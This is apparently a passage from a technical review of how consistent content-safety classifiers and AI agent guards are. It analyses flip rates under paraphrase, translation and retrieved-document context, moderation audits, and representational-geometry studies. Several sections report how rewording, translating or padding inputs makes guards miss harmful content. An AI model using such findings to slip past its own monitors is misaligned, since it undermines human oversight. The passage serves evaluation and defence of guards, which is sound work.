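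The 64% may be too low for real paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the candidates were equivalent and the filter made errors at the same rates, 96% of those it accepted would be correct. However, a failed paraphrase usually stays close to the original, which makes it harder to catch than an unrelated sentence. One published example rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorized visitors in. Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 after the rewording, and the change in meaning may justify some of that rise.

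### Separating rewording from noise

Some guards change their verdicts even when the wording stays the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026), which tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next step, such as sending an email. The tests covered 1,220 steps. As a placebo, they added a space at the end of the user's instruction and removed double spaces. This changed 12.7% of the verdicts of one guard, gpt-oss-120b. Six kinds of English rewording, including typing errors and a human paraphrase, changed between 12.4% and 14.9%. Most of the flips after rewording therefore came from noise, and a tester without the placebo would have attributed them to the wording.

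Averaged over the six rewordings, English rewording added at most 1.4 percentage points above the placebo rate for all but two of the guards. The exceptions were ShieldAgent (3.5 points) and AgentDoG (1.8), both built specifically to judge agents. Translating the instruction had a larger effect. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average increase ranged from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic.

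These figures do not show that current guards handle rewording well in general, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the user's instruction and left the agent's earlier steps and proposed action unchanged. In about 60% of the cases, those earlier steps restated most of the instruction in English. A content classifier that judges a single comment receives no such restatement. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of guards for text, images, audio and video, reports that guards are overly sensitive to superficial wording.

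### Counting flips

The label flip rate is the share of original texts for which at least one rewording changes the verdict. It rises with the number of rewordings, even if the classifier and the quality of the rewordings stay the same. If each of $k$ independent variants flips with probability $q$, the chance of at least one flip is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

At $q = 5\%$, this is 23% for 5 variants, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Two studies that report 23% and 40% may therefore have tested equally robust classifiers. The same problem arises within a study if a filter leaves three variants of one text and twelve of another.

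Real flips are not independent, because some texts lie much closer to the threshold than others. Suppose one text in ten flips on half of its rewordings and the rest never flip. The average flip rate per rewording is again 5%, but only about 10% of texts flip at least once, whether the tester uses 5 variants or 10. A tester should therefore report the share of rewordings that flip, the share of texts that flip at least once, and the number of variants used.

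If texts have different numbers of variants, the tester can convert them to a common number $k$. For a text with $n$ variants of which $f$ flip, the chance that a random selection of $k$ variants contains a flip is

$$1-\binom{n-f}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 10 variants, 2 flips and $k = 5$, this is 78%. Averaging this number over all texts with at least $k$ variants gives a rate that can be compared across studies.

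A confidence interval for the flip rate has to account for flips that cluster in a few original texts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's 1,220 steps came from only 58 different instructions. When they translated one request for a hotel in Paris into Turkish, the guard TS-Guard blocked 92% of its 26 steps, up from 12%. They resampled whole sequences of steps but not whole instructions, so they warn that their intervals are probably too narrow. As with the bootstrap for PR, a tester should resample whole original texts, here with all their variants.

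### Flip rates in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos measured flips in six open guard models, using chatbot answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a toxic-language dataset. They used the guard's own safety score to sort the original answers into confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 or higher). The threshold between unsafe and safe is 0.5. The last column gives the simplest fraction that matches the flip rate for confidently unsafe answers.

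| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Simplest fraction, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 1/2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 3/4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 3/5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 5/14 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 7/18 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 17/32 |

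The rates for confidently unsafe answers are alarming, but they probably rest on few answers. All six match fractions with a denominator of 32 or less. So do eleven of the twelve rates for confidently unsafe answers in a later test with other styles, and the twelfth matches 28/33. If each rate came from hundreds of answers, few would match such simple fractions. If ShieldGemma 9B's rate comes from 7 flips in 18 answers, its 95% interval runs from about 20% to 61%. These data are therefore not enough to rank the six guards by how often their confident "unsafe" verdicts flip.

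The confidently safe group must be much larger. A rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 answers, because a single flip in a smaller group would give a higher rate. The "average" flip rate that Pinneri and Louizos report gives the three groups equal weight regardless of their size. For Llama Guard 3 8B, this average is 44.5%. If the guard had rated 1,600 answers confidently safe, 30 ambiguous and 10 confidently unsafe, its rates would imply 4, 25 and 5 flipped answers, which is 34 of 1,640, or 2.1%.

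Score bands also make it difficult to compare guards. Temperature scaling, a method for making scores match actual accuracy, divides every logit by a constant. It cannot move a score across 0.5, so it doesn't change which answers flip. Yet Pinneri and Louizos found that it reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. With their constant of 5, every answer that originally scored between 0.004 and 0.996 becomes ambiguous, so the group gains many answers that rarely flip. Testers can avoid this by grouping texts by rank, such as the tenth of texts closest to the threshold.

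Average scores can also hide flips. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of polite refusals by hand and paired them with many user prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average safety score of 0.96, but with at least one prompt the score was 0.98 lower than for the standard refusal.

### Training a guard to be consistent

To reduce flips, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard to give all $n$ versions of an answer nearly the same score. They compute a target $\hat p$ from the scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and minimize

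$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|.$$

This requires no human labels, but the results depend heavily on the choice of target. With the mean as the target, flips among ambiguous answers fell to 14% in the three larger guards and 3% in the three smaller ones, but accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of labeled answers, also fell. The guards had shifted toward labeling everything safe, and in some of them no original answer remained in the confidently unsafe group.

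Pinneri and Louizos recommend choosing the target based on the shape of the scores. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, they use the 25th percentile, and if a few score much lower, they use the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, they use the 40th. The flip rate among ambiguous answers was about 30%, still higher than with the mean, but accuracy rose in five of the six guards, by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six. The equally weighted average flip rate fell by 58% from its starting value.

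They then tested the guards on four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate speech. The flip rate among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six guards. Among confidently safe answers it rose in three, including from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 8B and from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard 3 8B. If most answers were again confidently safe, those three guards became less consistent overall on the new styles. The groups are based on each guard's current scores, so answers can move between groups during training. A fairer comparison would group the answers once, by their scores before training.

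### Why always answering "safe" looks robust

A guard that calls every text safe has a flip rate of zero on any set of rewordings, and real guards can come close to calling everything safe. If "positive" means "unsafe" in the results from *CourtGuard* (2026), ShieldGemma 9B called 1,572 of 1,785 items safe and identified only 83 of the 799 unsafe ones. A guard like this gives few "unsafe" verdicts that a rewording could reverse.

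ShieldGemma 9B seems to behave similarly in the tests by Pinneri and Louizos. On BeaverTails, its accuracy was 47.6% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one of the two labels, was 0.616. These figures imply that the guard correctly gave that label to 42% of all answers and correctly gave the other label to only 5%. If the first label is "safe", which matches the guard's safety score, the guard caught very few unsafe answers.

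A guard can also look robust because its verdict doesn't depend on the part of the input that changes. In the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard and never changed its verdict under rewording or translation. When they removed the user's instruction, it still gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Its perfect consistency therefore doesn't measure how well it handles different wordings of a text that its verdict does depend on.

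Among texts that the classifier originally judged correctly, a tester should measure flips separately for each class and report how many texts each class contains. The tester can also add pairs of texts that should receive different verdicts. A classifier that calls both "You are an idiot" and "You are not an idiot" safe is consistent but wrong about the first. Functional tests include such pairs systematically and are also useful for measuring other kinds of shift.

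### Harmful flips and corrections

A flip can make a verdict worse or better. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in tests that added retrieved documents to a guard's input. Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and attach them to it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the guard receives the question with the documents attached, it has to judge text surrounded by harmless material.

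She and colleagues collected 6,795 harmful questions and added the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each. The added passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average across three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models, with a range of 3–24%. On average, 72% of a guard's changed verdicts went from correct to wrong.

Llama Guard 4 changed about 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those flips were harmful, meaning they went from "unsafe" to "safe". Harmful flips therefore affected about 21.6% of the questions, and corrections about 2.4%. Because all the questions were harmful, the difference between the two is the increase in the share of questions the guard missed, about 19 percentage points.

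The share of flips that are harmful depends heavily on the guard's original accuracy. Suppose a guard catches 900 of 1,000 harmful texts. After a change in context, it misses 90 of those 900 but catches 30 of the 100 it had missed before. Three quarters of the flips are harmful, even though only 10% of the correct verdicts changed, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. A tester should therefore divide the harmful flips by the number of originally correct verdicts, and the corrections by the number of originally wrong ones.

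On 1,569 safe questions, the documents changed about 14% of verdicts, but only 33% of those changes made a correct verdict wrong. Wikipedia text apparently pushes guards towards "safe", so they miss more harmful questions but raise fewer false alarms. Adding it would therefore lower accuracy in a test with only harmful questions and raise it in a test with only safe ones.

When the guards judged chatbot answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Because there were no labels for this test, She and colleagues examined 150 flips by hand and found 64% of them harmful. A single document caused many flips, and adding more had little further effect. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five guards that judged questions and for all five that judged answers. But it raised the share of harmful flips for four of the five that judged questions.

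### An audit of commercial moderation services

Achara and Chhabra tested services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, including Google's Perspective API, on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity collection and from political forums on Reddit. They either translated one sentence into German and back or had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the whole comment. They compared the share of comments that each service flagged before and after these changes.

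The share changed by 1.3–6.4 percentage points after back-translation and by 5.4–31.8 after rewriting. The largest change was for the OpenAI service on comments about sexual orientation. These figures are lower limits on the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If 12% of comments change from flagged to allowed and 10% change the other way, the share changes by 2 percentage points, although 22% of verdicts have flipped.

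The results by original verdict are more informative. Of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had flagged, only 35% were still flagged after rewriting. Some of these changes were justified, since 16 of the 100 rewritten Reddit comments in the manual check were no longer harmful. If the same proportion applies to the flagged comments, this explains at most 16 points of the 65-point drop. The rest may be failures, although some of the politer versions might also be acceptable under a policy against rude language.

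This audit used an older version of OpenAI's service. For the other three services, Achara and Chhabra set the threshold at 0.5, although Perspective's documentation recommends 0.7 or higher. The rates therefore may not apply to current versions of the services or to other thresholds.

### Functional tests and new collections

A functional test is a group of short texts, each with a known correct label, that all test one ability, such as understanding negation or recognizing when someone quotes an insult to object to it. Pinneri and Louizos cite HateCheck, the best-known suite of these tests for hate speech, among evidence that minor changes such as negation often break a classifier's intended behavior. A suite measures each ability separately. For example, a classifier might correctly flag 95% of direct insults but also flag 70% of the comments that quote an insult to condemn it. Because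 the texts are short and artificial, these rates do not predict the error rate on a real platform, where such quotations may be rare.

A cross-dataset test instead trains a classifier on one collection, such as newspaper comments, and applies it to another, such as chat messages. The difference in error rates measures same-label shift only if the labels mean the same thing in both collections. Achara and Chhabra ran into this problem with Google's Cloud Natural Language service, which has 16 categories, some unrelated to safety. They counted a comment as unsafe if any category scored at least 0.5, and the service flagged far more comments than the others did. Before comparing collections, a tester should have the same people relabel a sample of each under the same policy.

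The share of harmful texts may also differ between collections. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of allowed ones on every platform. In a collection that is half harmful, 94% of the texts it flags are harmful and its F1 score is 0.86. In a collection with 5% harmful texts, those figures fall to 46% and 0.58. The classifier behaves the same way in both cases, so a fall in F1 alone does not show a loss of robustness. It is safer to compare the share of harmful texts caught and the share of allowed texts wrongly flagged.

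Both rates still depend on the threshold, so a tester should also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random allowed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose harmful texts score 4 on average and allowed ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. If every score is 2 lower on a new platform, the share of harmful texts caught drops from 84% to 16%, but AUC stays at 0.998. Lowering the threshold to 1 would restore the original performance. If AUC also falls, changing the threshold cannot restore the lost performance.

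### When the embeddings change

A linear probe can fail on unchanged texts, because updating the underlying language model may change its activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, and trained linear probes on activation vectors from two Qwen models, with each vector scaled to length 1. They then perturbed the test comments' activations without retraining the probes.

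Adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate reduced AUC by less than 5% when $\sigma$ was below 0.01. At $\sigma = 0.028$, AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.50. The probes remained confident, and the average probability of the predicted label fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of errors, the probes gave the wrong label a probability above 0.8, so an operator who watched only the average confidence might not notice the failure.

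Noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ turns the activation by about 31 degrees, although Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about one degree. Noise of that size in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about $0.02\sqrt{896} = 0.6$, compared with 1 for the activation itself.

Their explanation of the collapse is also incomplete. They estimate that at $\sigma = 0.02$ the squared score is 2.8 times the variance of the noise, and treat this as the point where classification fails. But the score is then 1.67 times the noise's standard deviation, so under the flip-probability model from the previous section, the noise would change the verdict on only about 5% of such texts. A more likely cause is that the probe divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the training comments. If that standard deviation is 0.005, noise of 0.02 moves the coordinate by four standard deviations.

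Sahoo and colleagues also tried rotating the activations and shifting them all by the same vector, and report AUC near 0.5 at the largest disturbance in every case. The result for the shift is surprising, because the shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and so should hardly affect their order. They also found more confident errors with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion parameters than with a base model of 0.6 billion, but the difference in size may explain this.

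Real updates may change activations less, or mainly along directions the probe does not use. A tester can check this by running the same labeled texts through the old and new versions of a model and applying the old probe to both, provided the layer has the same width.

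## What studies of new classes and transfer found

The best evidence that effective dimension can predict failures comes from image classifiers tested on classes they were not trained on. Researchers run these tests by fitting linear probes to the frozen networks. In several studies, probes performed worse on networks with lower effective dimension. One of these studies also tested a shift that kept the labels the same, and the link did not hold in that case.

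### Networks that look equally good on familiar images

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for measurements on familiar images that predict how well a network's last hidden layer will work for new classes. They trained networks of nine designs, from five families, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories such as airplane, cat and dog. For each design, they ran every combination of four learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with three random seeds per combination. They trained five of the designs with two optimizers, SGD and AdamW, which are different rules for updating the weights.

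All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and 88–95% of the test images. Chou and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear probes on them to classify the hundred categories of CIFAR-100, which do not overlap with the ten in CIFAR-10. Networks with nearly the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly in how well their probes worked.

### Measuring a class by how hard it is to separate

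Chou and colleagues compared 18 measurements, including PR computed within each class and then averaged. Their two preferred measures come from GLUE, a theory that starts from the task of separating classes rather than from the spectrum.

The theory treats each class as a solid shape, made of the activations of its images and all their weighted averages. It projects the shapes onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and checks whether a linear boundary still separates them. The smallest number of dimensions at which this succeeds at least half the time is $N_{\text{crit}}$, so a low value means that the classes are easy to separate. The theory splits it into three parts:

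$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes, which is 2 in practice because Chou and colleagues analyze classes in pairs. $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of a class relative to its center's distance from the origin. $D_{\text{eff}}$ is their effective dimension, and $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ is a quantity between 0 and 1 that they call utility.

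To compute $D_{\text{eff}}$, they draw a random vector $t$ with variance 1 in every coordinate and find the point of each class that matters most for separation in that direction. Let $s$ be the displacement of this point from its average position. For spherical classes that vary independently of each other, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the average over classes of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{s^\top t}{\lVert s \rVert}\right)^2\right],$$

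the squared length of $t$ along the displacement. If a class fills a ball in $D$ dimensions, the displacement lines up with the part of $t$ that lies in those dimensions. The expected squared length of that part is $D$, so $D_{\text{eff}}$ is $D$. PR gives the same answer for a ball, but the two measures differ for less regular classes. $D_{\text{eff}}$ gives more weight to points that affect the boundary, and it falls if two classes vary along similar directions.

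Utility is low when a class has shrunk more than separation requires. Suppose two classes have a $D_{\text{eff}}$ of 10, an $R_{\text{eff}}$ of 1 and a utility of 0.9, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. If $R_{\text{eff}}$ falls to 0.1 and $D_{\text{eff}}$ stays at 10, the factor of 2 grows to 101. Separating two classes always takes at least one dimension, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ is at least 1 and utility can be at most 20/101, or about 0.2.

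### Correlations with accuracy on new classes

Chou and colleagues list on a conference poster how strongly each measurement correlated with probe accuracy in each of 16 combinations of design, optimizer and new-class collection. The new classes came from CIFAR-100 in 14 of the combinations and from ImageNet, a larger collection, in the other two. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of the 16 correlations.

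| Measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GLUE utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Within-class PR | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Within-class PR did nearly as well as the GLUE measures in most cases. Its correlation was at least 0.67 in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were VGG19 and EfficientNetB0 trained with AdamW, where the correlations of 0.24 and 0.20 were not statistically significant. The distance between activations of the same class also correlated positively in every combination. This distance reflects the overall size of a cloud of activations, which PR ignores.

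Test accuracy did predict new-class accuracy in some cases. For VGG19 trained with SGD, the two correlated at −0.96, slightly more strongly than effective dimension did at 0.94, so networks that did better on familiar classes tended to do worse on new ones. But for ResNet18 trained with AdamW, test accuracy correlated with new-class accuracy at 0.76, so a developer would not know in advance whether high test accuracy meant better or worse transfer.

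Each correlation was computed across networks of a single design, so it doesn't show whether a ResNet with a higher dimension than a VGG will transfer better. Each also includes at most 48 networks, trained with only 16 different recipes. Dimension might also predict transfer without affecting it. For example, strong weight decay might both lower the dimension and harm transfer for some other reason.

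The relationship between dimension and generalization must also reverse at some point, because untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalize poorly. Chou and colleagues therefore limit their claim to trained networks with similar accuracy on familiar images. The claim would not cover a comparison between two guard models with accuracies of 75% and 95%.

### Why easier separation can mean worse transfer

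In the formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$, a smaller $D_{\text{eff}}$ makes the known classes easier to separate. Training favors this separation, and the simplest way to achieve it may be to discard differences within a class. For example, a network that only has to tell cats from trucks can discard the difference between a tabby and a Siamese, which a probe for cat breeds would need. Chou and colleagues suspect that networks with low dimension and low utility rely on too few features, such as the grass behind cows in photographs.

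Training can lower the variance along a direction without removing the information there. Suppose the mean activations of spoilers and other comments on a film forum differ by 2 along some direction, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A probe with its threshold halfway between the means is 84% accurate. If training shrinks everything along that direction by a factor of ten, PR may fall, but a new probe can use a weight ten times as large and still be 84% accurate. If training instead reduces only the difference between the means to 0.2, accuracy drops to 54%. PR does not distinguish shrinking a direction from losing the information along it, so its correlation with transfer depends on how often the two occur together.

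### Predicting which pretrained weights transfer better

Chou and colleagues also tried their measures on networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers 20 network designs with two sets of weights each. All were trained to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and the newer weights are always more accurate on it. For each design, they predicted that the version with the higher effective dimension and the higher utility would transfer better. They made no prediction if either gap was smaller than the combined standard errors. They then trained linear probes on nine other collections, which included flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

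The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. The 126 comparisons cover the 14 designs in the paper's table across nine collections, although the paper's text gives the number of designs with a prediction as 15. The poster includes a fifteenth, ResNeXt-101, for which the rule was right on 5 of 9 collections. Including it would bring the total to 97 of 135, or 72%.

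The contrast with 37% makes the rule look better than it is. That figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to cover all 20 designs, including those for which the rule made no prediction. It also implies that the older weights usually transferred better. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule did better than this in only seven comparisons, all from Wide ResNet, the only design for which it selected the newer weights.

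Eight of the 14 designs are closely related members of one family, RegNet. The rule was right in 81% of the comparisons for these designs and in 63% of the rest. Other measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, so the result does not show that the GLUE measures work better than PR or any other measure of compression.

The two largest vision transformers, ViT-H and ViT-L, are the exceptions most relevant to guard models. Their "older" weights come from a general pretrained network with only a new linear head trained on ImageNet, and their "newer" weights come from fine-tuning the whole network. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to train a probe on a frozen language model or fine-tune the model into a guard. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension from 9.89 to 8.32 in ViT-H and from 9.56 to 6.49 in ViT-L, so the rule predicted worse transfer. That prediction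 was correct on only 1 of 9 collections for ViT-H and 4 of 9 for ViT-L. On aircraft, for example, fine-tuning raised ViT-H's accuracy from 46.9% to 55.2%. In a third, smaller vision transformer, the rule was right on 7 of 9 collections.

The network's weights were frozen in all of these tests. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned every weight on flowers or cars, the older and newer versions reached similar accuracy, though the older ones sometimes learned faster at first. So a developer who plans to retrain a whole guard for a new policy has less reason to care about its dimension than one who plans to add a probe.

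### Corrupted images with unchanged labels

Chou and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, fog, pixelation or other damage. These corruptions don't change the labels (a same-label shift), so the original network can classify the images without a new probe. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on these images, although it did not always work. The link between compression and failure that they had found for new classes did not extend to the corrupted images. This difference makes sense because a new probe can use any distinction the layer has kept, whereas the original head's weights are fixed.

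For content moderation, this is the study's most important limitation, because rewording is also a same-label shift. A developer who read only the correlations for new classes might choose a high-PR guard over a more accurate one, expecting it to handle paraphrases better. The results for corrupted images suggest choosing the more accurate guard instead.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is a well-studied extreme of the compression that Chou and colleagues measured. Late in training, the activations of each class concentrate around their mean. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and as far apart as possible. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. The head's weights line up with the class means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the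 nearest mean.

After complete collapse, the number of classes determines the pooled dimension. The positions of $K$ equally common class means, measured from the overall mean, add up to zero, so they span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Complete collapse makes the variance equal along $K-1$ directions and zero along all others, so pooled PR is exactly $K-1$. It would be 9 for CIFAR-10, 99 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for a classifier with only two classes, "harmful" and "allowed", whether the layer has 768 or 4,096 coordinates.

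Two class means span only one dimension even without collapse, because two points always lie on a line. Any further dimensions in a two-class layer must come from variation within the classes. Pooled and within-class participation ratios therefore differ most in two-class classifiers, which moderators often use.

Researchers often measure collapse with a score called NC1, which compares the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_B$:

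$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes an inverse restricted to the directions along which the class means differ. A low NC1 means strong collapse. With two classes, the means differ along only one direction, so NC1 is half the within-class variance along that direction, divided by the variance between the means.

In a two-class layer, NC1 can therefore indicate strong collapse even if most of the variation within the classes remains. In the earlier example, two classes shared 50 directions of variance 1, and the gap between their means added a variance of 50. NC1 is then 0.01, and it would stay at 0.01 if the variance along the other 49 directions rose from 1 to 100. A low NC1 in a two-label guard does not show that the layer has discarded everything but the verdict.

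NC1 was also an inconsistent predictor in Chou and colleagues' networks. Its correlation with new-class accuracy ranged from −0.50 to 0.89. The correlation was negative in three of the five designs trained with AdamW, so stronger collapse went with better transfer in those three.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often occurred on the training data but not on the test data. They regard it mainly as a fact about how training fits its examples. Collapse on test data must usually be incomplete, because a network would make no errors if every test image landed exactly on the point for its class and the head classified those points correctly. A network with 90% test accuracy therefore puts at least one image in ten somewhere else.

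The objection weakens any argument that infers the geometry of new images from collapse on training images. Training images can still help predict transfer, because Chou and colleagues found similarly strong correlations when they computed their measures on them. But the objection is another reason to measure a guard on new texts instead of its training texts.

### The tunnel effect

Compression also varies within a network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of several image classifiers. In the 19-layer VGG-19, a probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The remaining layers, which Masarczyk and colleagues call the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the activations. The numerical rank of the activations fell to about ten, the number of classes, while activations of the same class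 moved closer together and the class centers moved apart.

They then trained probes on each layer for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these new classes usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it, along with the rank. In further experiments that varied the training classes, networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and transferred worse.

In an experiment that resembles a change of policy, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and it largely forgot the first task. A new linear head for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy using the layers before the tunnel, but only 56.1% using the tunnel's output. Much of the information the head needed was still available in the middle of the network but not at the end.

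Rank and new-class accuracy fell together across layers of the same network, but many other properties also grow or shrink with depth, and they would correlate with accuracy too. The result supports trying a probe on earlier layers, but it does not show that a guard whose last layer has lower rank than another guard's will transfer worse.

### More classes weaken the tunnel

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel effect is. They trained 64 networks under varying conditions and fitted 8,604 linear probes. Their main measure is the accuracy of the probe on the last hidden layer divided by the accuracy of the best probe on any layer. If the best layer gives 80% accuracy on new classes and the last one gives 60%, the network retains 75% of its performance.

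By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, retaining less than 80%, and four had practically none. Several conditions made a difference:

- **Classes.** With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, going from 10 to 50 or 100 classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding images without adding classes had a much smaller effect.
- **Varied copies.** Networks trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images retained 78% on average, compared with 64% for networks trained without them.
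- **Depth.** An 11-layer VGG network retained 89% and a 17-layer version 69%.
- **Resolution.** Networks trained on larger images usually retained more.

The networks trained on CIFAR images always had a tunnel. But of eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only the two ResNet-50 models had one, and theirs were weak. Harun and colleagues also failed to reproduce the result about forgetting. When they trained a ResNet-18 on two sets of 50 classes, retraining with the tunnel in place recovered more of the first task than retraining without it (51% compared with 46% on small images).

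They conclude that findings from small image collections often do not hold for larger ones. Chou and colleagues' correlations may not either, since they all come from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their test on ImageNet weights, where the tunnel is usually weak or absent, gave a much less convincing result.

Harun and colleagues based all three of their measures on probe accuracy rather than dimension. They therefore identified conditions that protect transfer, but didn't test how much of the protection comes from a higher PR or rank.

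### Changing collapse on purpose

Correlations alone cannot establish whether compression harms transfer or only accompanies it. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) changed the amount of collapse directly in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They began by measuring collapse in the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were worse for classifying new classes (correlation −0.60) but better for detecting images that belonged to no known class (correlation 0.77). When familiar classes form tight clusters, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall clearly outside them.

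To get both benefits, they divided the network into two parts. In the main part, which they use for transfer, they discourage collapse by adding a term to the training loss. They scale each activation in a batch of $N$ images to length 1, written $\bar z_n$, and minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \min_{i \neq n}\lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i\rVert.$$

The term grows without limit as any activation approaches its nearest neighbor, so it pushes activations apart. A second, smaller part of the network then forces the classes back into tight clusters, and the paper uses the output of this part to detect unfamiliar images. The paper reports that this design did well at both tasks across several datasets and network types.

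The added term estimates the entropy of the activations, which connects it to effective dimension. For a normal distribution with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the entropy is a constant plus $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\lambda_i$. If the total variance is fixed, entropy and PR are both highest when all eigenvalues are equal. Training for higher entropy should therefore tend to raise PR.

This is better evidence for a causal effect than any of the correlations, but it concerns collapse rather than dimension alone. Pushing neighbors apart also increases the distances within each class, and either change could explain why the probe does better. The test was a probe for new classes, as in the studies of the tunnel. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan explicitly exclude noise and other changes that leave the labels the same.

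### What carries over to a two-class text classifier

The studies give some support for using dimension to choose a layer or model for new categories. If several versions of a guard have similar accuracy, a developer who expects to add probes for categories not yet defined could reasonably prefer the version with the higher within-class PR. Once the developer has a few hundred labeled examples of a new category, such as spoilers, training a probe on each version is a more direct test. Trying probes on several layers may also help, because the last layer may have discarded information needed to detect the new category.

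Whether two-label text classifiers have a strong tunnel is harder to judge. The trend with the number of classes suggests that they should, since two is the smallest possible number, but this is an extrapolation. The class-count comparison by Masarczyk and colleagues went no lower than three classes, where the tunnel in VGG-19 began at layer 6 instead of layer 7. Most guards also start from a language model trained to predict the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which resembles training with very many classes, and fine-tuning on two labels may undo only part of the effect. The results for the two large vision transformers also show that fine-tuning can lower the measured dimension and still improve transfer.

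A developer could test the effect of labels by training the same language model twice on the same texts, once with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and once with labels for every category a text violates. If the image results carry over, the second model should have a higher within-class PR, and probes trained on it should better detect a category left out of the labels.

The image studies offer little reason to rely on dimension to predict robustness to rewording. The closest test used corrupted images, and accuracy on ordinary images predicted performance better than any measure of dimension did. That test cannot settle how a guard responds to a more politely worded threat, because fog and pixelation remove detail from a picture, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

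## What studies of small perturbations and attacks found

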